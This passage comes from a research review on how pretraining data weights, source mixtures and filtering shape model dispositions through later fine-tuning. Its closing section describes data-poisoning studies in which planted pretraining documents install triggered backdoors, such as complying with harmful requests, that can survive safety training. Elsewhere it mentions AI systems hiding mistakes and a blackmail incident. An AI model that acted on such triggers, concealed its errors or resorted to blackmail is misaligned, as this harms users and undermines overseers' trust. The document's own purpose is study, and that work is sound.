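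Xu and colleagues concluded that the weights keep their effect when a linear model cannot separate the data. On the part of the data where errors are unavoidable, the weighted loss has a single finite minimum whose location depends on the weights, so further training does not remove their effect. As an illustration, Vo trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points. A straight boundary could not separate them, and its position still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network separated the same points completely, and its final predictions did not depend on the weights.

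### Weights that change during training

Developers can also adjust the weights as training proceeds, for example by raising them on whatever the model finds hard. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that this doesn't escape the problem. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.)

They argue that when a linear model is trained with squared-error loss, each example moves the parameters by a multiple of its input, and the example's weight affects only the size of that multiple. The total movement from the starting point is therefore a linear combination of the training inputs. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such movement fits every example perfectly, so any weighting that brings the training loss to zero must end there. For example, with a single training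 example whose input is (1, 2) and whose target is 5, training that starts at (0, 0) can reach only multiples of (1, 2). Of these, only (1, 2) fits the target, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The parameters (5, 0) would fit equally well, but gradient descent can't reach them from (0, 0).

The result extends to very wide neural networks, because their parameters move so little during training that a linear model closely approximates the networks. Zhai and colleagues prove that the gap between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4, so making a network 16 times as wide halves the bound. The proof is for squared error. It doesn't cover the setting of Byrd and Lipton's main experiments, because with cross-entropy and no regularisation the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation fails.

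Zhai and colleagues also worked out how strong regularisation must be for the weights to matter. If a regularised wide network still gets its training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted, unregularised network by at most a constant times √ε. The weights can therefore change the result only when regularisation is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. In a demonstration on six images of handwritten digits, weighted and unweighted training reached the same final parameters with a regularisation penalty of 0.1, but different ones with a penalty of 10, at which the training loss no longer fell to zero.

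The convergence proofs assume that every example's weight stays above zero. The classifier must eventually fit any such example, however small its weight, so even extreme down-weighting cannot move the final boundary. Filtering can move it because it sets an example's weight to zero, and the classifier then doesn't have to fit that example.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), one of the methods to which the proofs apply, repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group of training examples currently has the highest loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), the groups include rare cases in which a shortcut fails. In the Waterbirds data, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, hair colour correlates with gender.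 The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a misleading clue. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, for ordinary training followed by group DRO.

| Data | Near-perfect fit to training data | Strong L2 penalty | Training stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% → 76.9% | 21.3% → 84.6% | 6.7% → 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% → 41.1% | 37.8% → 86.7% | 25.0% → 88.3% |
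| MultiNLI (BERT) | 65.7% → 66.4% | No improvement | 66.0% → 77.7% |

Once a network fits almost every training example, no group has a high loss for group DRO to reduce. Group DRO then had almost no effect on CelebA and MultiNLI, although it still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points. Some of the larger gains elsewhere in the table arise because regularisation made ordinary training worse on rare groups. Even so, group DRO with early stopping beat the best ordinary result on all three datasets. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation and stopping time, fixed weights raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.8 to 83.3 per cent but slightly lowered it on MultiNLI.

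### Whether pretraining meets the conditions

The results about fading weights apply only to models that can fit their training data almost perfectly and train long enough to do so. Pretraining is very far from meeting these conditions. After "The meeting will take place on", several weekdays are possible, and no model can predict the right one every time. The lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is given the tokens before it.

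In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) worked out where gradient descent ends up in this setting when only the model's final layer is trained. If that layer is large enough, the model's probabilities match the relative frequencies of the tokens that followed each context in the training text, and the probability of every other token approaches zero.

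Document weights have a lasting effect here because they change these frequencies. Suppose the words "The AI found its mistake and" occur ten times in stories about deception, followed by "hid" eight times and "reported" twice. They also occur ten times elsewhere, with the counts reversed. With equal weights, the model learns a 50 per cent chance of "hid". If the stories have a weight of 3, the weighted counts are 26 and 14, and the chance rises to 65 per cent. If a filter removes the stories, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Training for longer on the same weighted text only brings the model closer to these figures. When every occurrence of a context has the same weight, as in the earlier example of the Python file, weighting doesn't change the ratio.

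But unpredictable text does not guarantee that the weights keep their effect. Byrd and Lipton swapped the labels on 5 per cent of their cat and dog images, so that no rule could be right every time, and the effect of the weights still faded. The network was large enough to memorise the wrong labels. A language model could in principle do the same, since most long passages occur only once in a corpus, which leaves the model only one next token to memorise for each.

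Pretraining uses too much data and too few passes for this to happen. The 7B version of Olmo 3 had about 840 pretraining tokens for every parameter, and even the best web pages in the example quality curve appeared only seven times. Thrampoulidis's guarantee that a final layer can reach the entropy limit requires the layer's input to have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Real models typically have thousands of dimensions, far fewer than the number of contexts. More complex networks can reach the limit with fewer dimensions, but there is no evidence that pretraining comes close to memorising trillions of tokens.

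The change between lasting and fading weights is gradual. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed a final layer that has fewer parameters than training examples and cannot separate them. Let π be the rare class's share of the data, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. In their model, which uses squared error, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

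r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

If the rare class is 20 per cent of the data, the usual weight is 4. With one feature for every five examples (δ = 0.2), the formula gives 7. As δ approaches 0.4, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that no weight equalises the errors. With far more examples than features, the correction almost disappears and the usual weight is about right. Pretraining resembles this last case, though this is only an analogy.

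Pretraining also ends while the model is still learning rare material, and weights have their strongest effect early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other at step 183. With weights, it learned all of these distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weighted and unweighted versions eventually reach the same predictions.

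Extra weight on a rare subject can therefore give a language model a real but temporary lead. If later training covers the same subject, the unweighted model may catch up, and the difference between the two would vanish even though the weighted model had forgotten nothing. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes source weights in pretraining as shaping what a model knows, which fits this account.

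### Stages that come closer

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples for dozens of epochs comes much closer to the theorems' conditions, because a large model can memorise such a set. The weights on individual examples should then matter less and less. Most fine-tuning stops well before that point. The weights still had an effect in *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), where adding them to a filtered fine-tuning set improved the results if their calculation accounted for how the optimiser scales its updates, and made them worse if it did not.

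Preference training most closely resembles these classifiers mathematically. DPO applies a logistic loss to the difference between the scores of the better and worse answers, so a model that ranks every pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps. Training for many epochs on a fixed set of pairs could therefore make the effect of their weights fade, although developers usually stop after very few. Reinforcement learning fits the theorems least well, because the model keeps generating new answers and has no fixed dataset to memorise.

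In Zhai and colleagues' linear model, the final parameters depend on the training examples and the starting point. When a developer fine-tunes a model, pretraining supplies that starting point. Fine-tuning moves the parameters only in directions that its own inputs span, so the model's output for a new input at right angles to all of those inputs stays exactly as pretraining left it, no matter how many epochs follow. This is a linear version of falling back on the pretraining prior, Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail. Real networks share parameters across tasks, so few inputs are this isolated, and how much of the prior survives in a trained assistant has to be measured experimentally.

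## Choosing the shares of web text, code and books

Every developer who trains on several sources chooses mixture weights, even if only by leaving each source at its natural size. Researchers mostly look for weights that lower loss and raise benchmark scores, and they usually stop before post-training. A few experiments have continued through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and these are a better guide to which effects of the mixture last.

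The simplest rules give every source an equal share or a share proportional to its size. Temperature sampling is a compromise that raises each source's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add to 1. The multilingual model XLM-R used a T of 3.33, which in a corpus of two languages would raise one language's share from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. In *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) still count equal and proportional shares as strong baselines, although more elaborate methods often find better mixtures.

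### How DoReMi learns the weights

The best-known early method, DoReMi, uses two small models to choose the weights for a large one. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) tested it mainly on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources.

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the Pile's default weights.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, and adjust the weights at every step. The adjustment depends on each source's excess loss, which is the average over its tokens of max(proxy loss − reference loss, 0). Multiply each weight by exp(excess loss), then rescale the weights to add to 1. A small fixed share for every source stops any weight from reaching zero.
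3. Average the weights over all the steps, and train a model with 8 billion parameters on text sampled in those proportions.

Suppose web text, books and code each have a weight of one third, and their excess losses are 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The multipliers are about 1.35, 1.11 and 1, so the new weights are 39.1, 32.0 and 28.9 per cent. Group DRO uses the same update, but with loss instead of excess loss. Some text, such as random strings, has a high loss for any model, and training on more of it would teach the model nothing. Subtracting the reference model's loss leaves roughly the part of the loss that a model of this size could still remove by training.

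The resulting weights were very different from the defaults.

| Source in the Pile | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Books3 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| GitHub code | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Scientific preprints | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reading tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained with the default weights. It matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was also lower on all 22 sources, including scientific preprints, whose share DoReMi had cut by a factor of 29. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples from very predictable or very unpredictable sources, and that what it learns from the sources in between carries over to the rest. A source's share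 is therefore a poor measure of how well the finished model predicts it.

DoReMi's weights depend on the proxy model. A 1-billion-parameter proxy added the most weight to a different collection of web pages than the smaller proxy did, and its weights improved the large model less. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) also reports that the weights can swing widely during training, so reaching a stable mixture may require processing much of the corpus.

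Multiplying a source's loss by a weight is equivalent, on average, to sampling that source more often. The 1-billion-parameter proxy, trained with weighted losses, did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on every source. A model of that size trained on text sampled according to the average of the proxy's weights beat the ordinary model on 19 of the 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from weighting the loss instead of sampling, but the proxy's weights also changed during training while the other model's stayed fixed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

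### Fitting a curve to many small runs

A second family of methods trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts their losses, and picks the mixture with the best prediction. Data-mixing laws, one such method, use the formula

loss on source i = c_i + b_i × exp(−Σ A_ij p_j)

where p_j is the share of source j and A_ij measures how much source j helps with source i. If c is 2, b is 1 and only code helps with code, with A = 3, then raising the share of code from 10 to 20 to 40 per cent lowers the loss on code from 2.74 to 2.55 to 2.30. Each addition helps, but by less and less. RegMix, another of these methods, fits decision trees instead of a fixed formula. It used 512 models with only a million parameters each to choose among 17 sources.

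In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several methods with stratified sampling, which gives every source an equal share. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Skill-It beat equal shares on five of the six combinations, data-mixing laws on four, DoReMi on three and DoGE on one. Their own method, Aioli, beat them on all six, but by only 0.27 points on average. DoReMi's worst result was 6.9 points above a baseline perplexity of 41.6. DoReMi was somewhat at a disadvantage because it aims to improve whichever source lags furthest behind, while the test measured average perplexity.

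The formulas themselves were sound. When Chen, Hu and colleagues fitted the data-mixing formula to full training runs, it explained about 99 per cent of the variation in loss. The methods that adjust weights during training failed mainly because they poorly estimated how training on one source affects the loss on another. DoReMi, for instance, assumes there is no such effect.

More recent work has made the fitting approach more reliable. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. Tests on models with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as tests on 1-billion-parameter models (a rank correlation of at least 0.89), while tests on 1-million-parameter models were much less reliable (0.73). The method uses about three 30-million-parameter models per source and limits how often the final mixture may repeat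 any source. In a test with 64 sources and topics, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture needed a third as many steps to match the final performance of one trained on natural proportions.

### What the scores leave out

Mixture weights clearly affect how efficiently a model learns, but these methods would miss most changes in its dispositions. Chen, Murray and colleagues scored models on 52 tasks that cover only mathematics, code and common-sense questions. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) evaluates mixtures by their average rank on benchmarks of language understanding, mathematics and code. None of these tasks gives a model a reason to deceive anyone or an opportunity to hide a mistake.

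Average loss is even less sensitive. Suppose one token in a million shows whether an AI system reports its own error, and a new mixture cuts the model's probability of the correct token in those places from 60 to 1 per cent. Loss on those tokens rises by log 60, or about 4.1, which adds only 0.000004 to the average loss. DoReMi lowered average loss on the Pile by about 0.24, roughly 60,000 times as much. An optimiser that minimises average loss could therefore make the model much less honest without visibly changing that loss.

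Chen, Miao and colleagues write that narrow or biased mixtures may complicate later safety training. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that tested it. The experiments that did continue into post-training measured style and reasoning ability, so the effect of ordinary mixture weights on dispositions after post-training is largely unknown.

### Reinforcement learning amplifies one style

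In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions in two different styles of code, while OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary English. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the format.

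A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three sets, at first mixed the formats. Within one pass over the GSM8K questions, it was writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose sharply, but the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct had fallen slightly by the end, a sign that its answers had become less varied.

Doubling the copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining mixture changed which answer format dominated after reinforcement learning. With TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the base model gave 62 per cent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format, but reinforcement learning made TinyGSM dominant. With eight copies, the base model divided its answers in much the same way, but reinforcement learning made OpenMathInstruct1 dominant, even though the model's TinyGSM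 answers were more accurate at the start. Final accuracy was also lower than with four copies. If reinforcement learning had only changed how often the model chose each format, the more accurate format should have become dominant. Perhaps the additional copies changed how quickly each format improved during reinforcement learning.

The result also depended on model size and training method. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same three sets settled on English, which had been its least common format. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the minority formats, and repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers produced only a mild shift.

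Two base models that produced nearly the same mix of formats ended up with opposite habits after identical reinforcement learning. A developer who compared only the base models would have concluded that the additional copies hardly mattered, and the same comparison could miss a changed disposition. This result is not itself evidence of a changed disposition, because format is a matter of style and the GSM8K questions closely resemble the pretraining problems.

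### Whether fine-tuning can catch up

If a mixture leaves out some kind of text, a developer can try to supply it later. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Front-Loading Reasoning* with 8-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline model saw only general text, mathematics and code. For the other models, 20 per cent of the tokens were worked reasoning problems from a small, high-quality set, a large and varied set, or both. All the models then had supervised fine-tuning on the same high-quality set, and one version of the baseline had twice as much of this fine-tuning.

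| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average score after pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with doubled fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so scores can be compared only within a column. Even with twice as much fine-tuning, the baseline scored below the weakest of the other models. After reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7, compared with 37.9 for the baseline.

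On the tests used both before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage, the advantage persisted but did not grow overall. The gap fell from 21.9 to 18.8 points on the four mathematics tests and rose from 17.9 to 18.5 on the three science tests. Akter and colleagues describe the advantage as growing at every stage, but the mixture of tests changed between stages.

The experiment also doesn't separate the timing of reasoning data from its amount. Pretraining supplied about 200 billion tokens of it, while fine-tuning supplied 4.8 million examples, probably far fewer tokens. The baseline may have lagged because it saw less reasoning data in total. Fine-tuning data could also outweigh the pretraining mixture. Models pretrained on reasoning data averaged 32.3 in mathematics after fine-tuning on the large, varied set, while the baseline reached 42.8 after high-quality fine-tuning.

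The result in the last two rows of the table resembles the finding on formats. Adding the high-quality set to the large one did not change the average after pretraining, but raised it by more than 4 points after fine-tuning. Since the fine-tuning used the same high-quality set, part of the gain may come from training on it twice.

Even a very small share of the pretraining data can determine what later training achieves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used artificial arithmetic problems with the same logic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, and added only the simplest problems from a second. They then applied reinforcement learning with equal amounts of both settings.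 The models failed to transfer their skill to the second setting if it had made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, but at 1 per cent they could solve even its 20-operation problems. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that a model produces, and without that 1 per cent the models apparently produced too few.

### Replaying pretraining data

Some of the apparent need for early data comes from inefficient fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, developers sometimes mix in general text like that used in pretraining, a practice called replay, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay also helps the model learn the new material. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from a target subject (mathematics, code or instruction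 following). Without replay, fine-tuning would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss. They suggest that replay helps by reducing instability in the first steps of fine-tuning and by limiting overfitting to a small dataset.

They then allowed some of the target data into pretraining. Replay alone achieved all of the possible improvement for code, about 67 per cent of it for mathematics and 46 per cent for instruction following. Replay helped most when pretraining contained none of the target data, and it no longer helped with code when three quarters of that data was in pretraining. In fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, replay also raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points on web navigation and 2 points on questions in Basque.

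*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by contrast, concludes that developers should include specialised data as early in training as possible, because those who rely on fine-tuning alone need a larger model to get the same performance. The two results are compatible, since replay closed only part of the gap for mathematics and instructions. But comparisons between early and late data should include replay, or they will exaggerate how much can be achieved only in pretraining.

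Replay also makes it harder to tell whether an effect is durable. Replayed text from the altered mixture keeps reinforcing the alteration during fine-tuning, while text from an ordinary web corpus may bring back what the developer had filtered out. Researchers who test durability should say whether the later training included replay, and from which mixture.

### Thresholds in the mixture

The data-mixing formula assumes that a small change in a source's share causes a small change in loss. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that this assumption can fail badly for individual facts. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies recalled almost nothing when the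 biographies made up 30 per cent of the tokens or less. At 40 per cent, it recalled about 80 per cent of the facts. A 70-million-parameter model trained on fewer biographies had a similar threshold, between 25 and 30 per cent.

Longer training barely helped. At a 20 per cent share, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens of training, which included each biography about 3,000 times. As the share fell, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose exponentially or faster.

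Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition for limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so training uses its capacity wherever it lowers the total loss most. Suppose a unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 1 or the loss on web text by 0.4. If biographies make up 25 per cent of the tokens, storing them lowers the total loss by 0.25, while learning more about web text lowers it by 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, so the model learns no biographies. At 30 per cent, the figures are 0.30 and 0.28, so storing biographies now lowers the total loss more.

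Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact occurs in training, so removing data can help. Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies but kept the biographies' total share of the tokens the same, so each remaining one appeared twice as often. Accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to 37 per cent. Raising the biographies' share might have achieved this too, but weakened the model's general ability.

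A model can learn a single fact only once its source's share passes a threshold, even though the curves that mixture optimisers fit are smooth. A real source contains many facts, some common and some rare, and each has its threshold at a different share, so the average over all of them changes gradually. Behaviour therefore does not change in proportion to a source's weight. Halving the share may leave one fact intact and eliminate another, and the source's average loss cannot be used to predict which.

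It also limits where the earlier formula for text from hidden sources applies. In that formula, halving a source's share halves its prior odds, but this assumes the model has learned each source perfectly. If a source's share is too small for the model to learn anything distinctive about it, changing the share will have no effect until the share crosses the threshold.

No comparable experiment has established a threshold for a disposition. Any threshold might be much lower than for biographies, because a model can learn the same simple pattern from a thousand stories in which an AI system admits mistakes, but it has to memorize each biography separately. Gu and colleagues did find thresholds for a shared procedure, calculating the slope of a line, so a pattern shared across examples isn't necessarily learned gradually as its share of the data grows.

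Tests on small models are risky for this reason. In experiments with biographies of varying frequency, the lowest frequency at which a model learned a fact was roughly proportional to the model's size to the power −1.15. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often. If a small model no longer learns a source's contents after a developer cuts that source by 90 per cent, a model ten times as large may still learn them.

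## Biases, reverting behaviour and planted triggers that outlast fine-tuning

The mixture experiments that continued into post-training measured answer formats and reasoning ability, which are weak evidence about dispositions. Other researchers have studied behaviour more directly, testing whether fine-tuning replaces a model's biases, whether a fine-tuned model reverts towards its earlier behaviour, and whether it keeps a habit planted in a few pretraining documents.

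### Swapping the fine-tuning data between two models

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational choice. People tend to prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are the same, and language models can make the same mistake. Fine-tuned models often have stronger biases than base models, so fine-tuning seems to be responsible. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the fine-tuning data between two models.

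They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 had originally been used to turn OLMo into an assistant, and Flan had been used for T5. They ran each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one with a biasing element. In the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses an allocation level in response to both prompts, but the biasing prompt first includes a question about whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias.

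Itzhak and colleagues chose these two models because some of their biases moved in opposite directions during their original fine-tuning. The table shows the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias on valid arguments (a tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is).

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
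| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

After the swap, most of the OLMo-based models still had negative scores on these two biases, and most of the T5-based models still had positive ones. Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's scores on all 32 biases as a point and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. When models were grouped by instruction data instead, the averages were 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between them, barely different from random groups. The pattern was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

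The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but sharing a base brought two models only about 11 per cent closer together. The scores were also noisy. Even averaged over three seeds, they correlated with the original assistants' scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, so the experiment can't show that the biases come from the data. Pretraining one architecture on several corpora could show that, but Itzhak and colleagues considered it too expensive.

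The base models in the table score close to zero, so whatever pretraining contributed was hardly visible until fine-tuning brought it out, much as with the answer formats in *Echo Chamber*.

### When the fine-tuning data contains the bias

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict a person's occupation from an online biography and, separately, to classify Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or not. The occupation task used more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they either added noise to the model's word representations, subtracted the part of those representations associated with a bias, or replaced the pretrained model with an untrained one.

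None of this changed the occupation classifier much. Subtracting the bias made the pretrained model less likely to link occupations with particular pronouns, as intended. After fine-tuning, though, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. Even when Steed and colleagues applied the correction at 50 times its normal strength, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the uncorrected pattern. For a model with no pretraining, the correlation was 0.93. Every model learned the bias from the biographies during fine-tuning, regardless of its pretraining.

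Steed and colleagues then tried to correct the fine-tuning data. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation had almost no effect on the pretrained model. In the toxicity task, they deleted every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay". A model without pretraining lost its old pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09 with the original), but the pretrained model kept its own (0.93). Their pretrained classifier labelled the word "gay" as toxic even when it was the entire comment. They suspect it learned this association from pejorative uses of the word on the web.

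The deletion experiment largely reconciles the two papers. Fine-tuning determined the bias when its data included many directly relevant examples, and pretraining determined it when those examples were missing. Instruction datasets contain few problems in which anchoring or the certainty effect would matter, so Itzhak and colleagues were mostly testing what happens without such examples. The odds formula for hidden sources predicts the same pattern, because an example changes the odds between sources only if they assign it different probabilities.

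Itzhak and colleagues swapped the whole base model, whereas Steed and colleagues mostly edited the model's word representations, which may be a shallow change. Training a model to be less biased seems to work better than editing its representations. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, first fine-tuned a model with an objective that penalised bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without that objective. Some of the reduction in bias carried over. None of the three experiments changed the pretraining text, so they can only suggest what filtering would do. If a developer filters stereotypes out of the pretraining data and then fine-tunes on data full of them, the stereotypes will probably come back.

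### Training a model one way and then back

In the bias experiments, the later training either taught a behaviour or left it alone. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies later training that reverses an earlier stage. It argues that models are "elastic", meaning that a pretrained model resists moving away from its original behaviour and a fine-tuned model readily returns to it.

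To test resistance, they divided a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and trained a model on each in turn, saving a copy after each part (early, middle and late). They then trained the early copy on answers written by the middle one, which continues in the direction of fine-tuning (forward), and the middle copy on answers written by the early one, which goes back towards the base model (backward). They did the same with the other pairs. Across three Llama models and three datasets, training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. The forward loss was 0.1 to 42 per cent higher, with a median of 8 per cent.

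The consistency is striking, but I would not read much into the size of the gaps, because a model's loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If the early copies wrote more predictable answers, the backward loss would be lower even if the models had no tendency to revert, and the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues taught models one behaviour and then its opposite. In one task, the models continued film reviews after training on 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews, and again after further training on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In the other, they answered users' questions after training on safe answers, and again after training on unsafe ones. The models trained on the most positive or safe examples started with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below the others'. In every case, scores fell steeply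 and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep fall as a return to pretraining behaviour and the levelling off as resistance to moving beyond it.

The pattern also appeared when they trained on negative film reviews first and positive ones second, so the cause isn't just that bad behaviour is easier to learn. It also appeared when the second stage used DPO, and in a model with 72 billion parameters. The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining text (from 0.1 trillion to 3 trillion tokens).

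These experiments show that a small amount of opposing data can undo a much larger amount of fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that the model is returning to its pretraining behaviour, because training on negative reviews makes a model more negative rather than restoring the mixture of opinions in its pretraining text. The curves could also cross because a model that has read 10,000 positive reviews has learned how film reviews are written, so it may need fewer negative ones to learn the change in tone. Similarly, larger models learn most things from fewer examples. A more direct test would be to continue training on neutral text and measure whether the taught behaviour fades towards its old level. Researchers have since studied this question in models pretrained on text about AI.

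### Why the larger dataset might dominate

Ji and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model's probabilities to compress text, storing a passage with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A passage with probability 1/2 takes about 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes about 10. Training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress its data better.

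A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. Suppose it has to compress a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller one D₃ (some later fine-tuning). Ji and colleagues prove that, as D₃ grows, the compression of D₂ changes faster than that of D₁ by a factor proportional to

k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

For Olmo 3's pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, k would be about 130. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the weaker spring stretches more.

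If 1,000 alignment examples all recommend one response, adding 100 that recommend another cuts the first response's share from 100 to 91 per cent. If a million pretraining examples all recommend the first response, the same 100 additions cut its share by only 0.01 of a percentage point. This comparison puts rough numbers on the argument from data volume in *Alignment Pretraining*.

The theorem has serious limits, however. It treats all the data as one pool, so the order of training doesn't matter. Under that assumption, Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning should barely affect the model where the two datasets disagree. Real fine-tuning has a far larger effect because it comes last and concentrates on a narrow range of text. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of texts in all three datasets follow a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve, with the same parameters, which Ji and colleagues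 name as their main theoretical limitation.

The proof also has a problem with its sign. Their "normalised compression rate" is a constant minus the length of the compressed text relative to the original, and they prove that it rises as D₃ grows. By that definition, a rise means shorter codes and better prediction, but they interpret it as worse. The proof therefore supports a claim about the relative size of the two changes, but not the claim that further training damages alignment, for which the evidence has to come from the experiments.

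### Behaviour planted in a few pretraining documents

Security researchers have run some of the clearest tests of what survives post-training. They study data poisoning, a hostile form of synthetic insertion in which an attacker adds documents to a training corpus to plant a behaviour. Often the planted behaviour is a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called a trigger. Because the researchers know what they planted and can train an unpoisoned model for comparison, they can trace the poison's effect through every later stage of training.

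Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was planted text. They then trained the models to be helpful and safe, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each set of models had one of four planted behaviours.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Measurable after fine-tuning and DPO |
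|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the text of its prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Yes |

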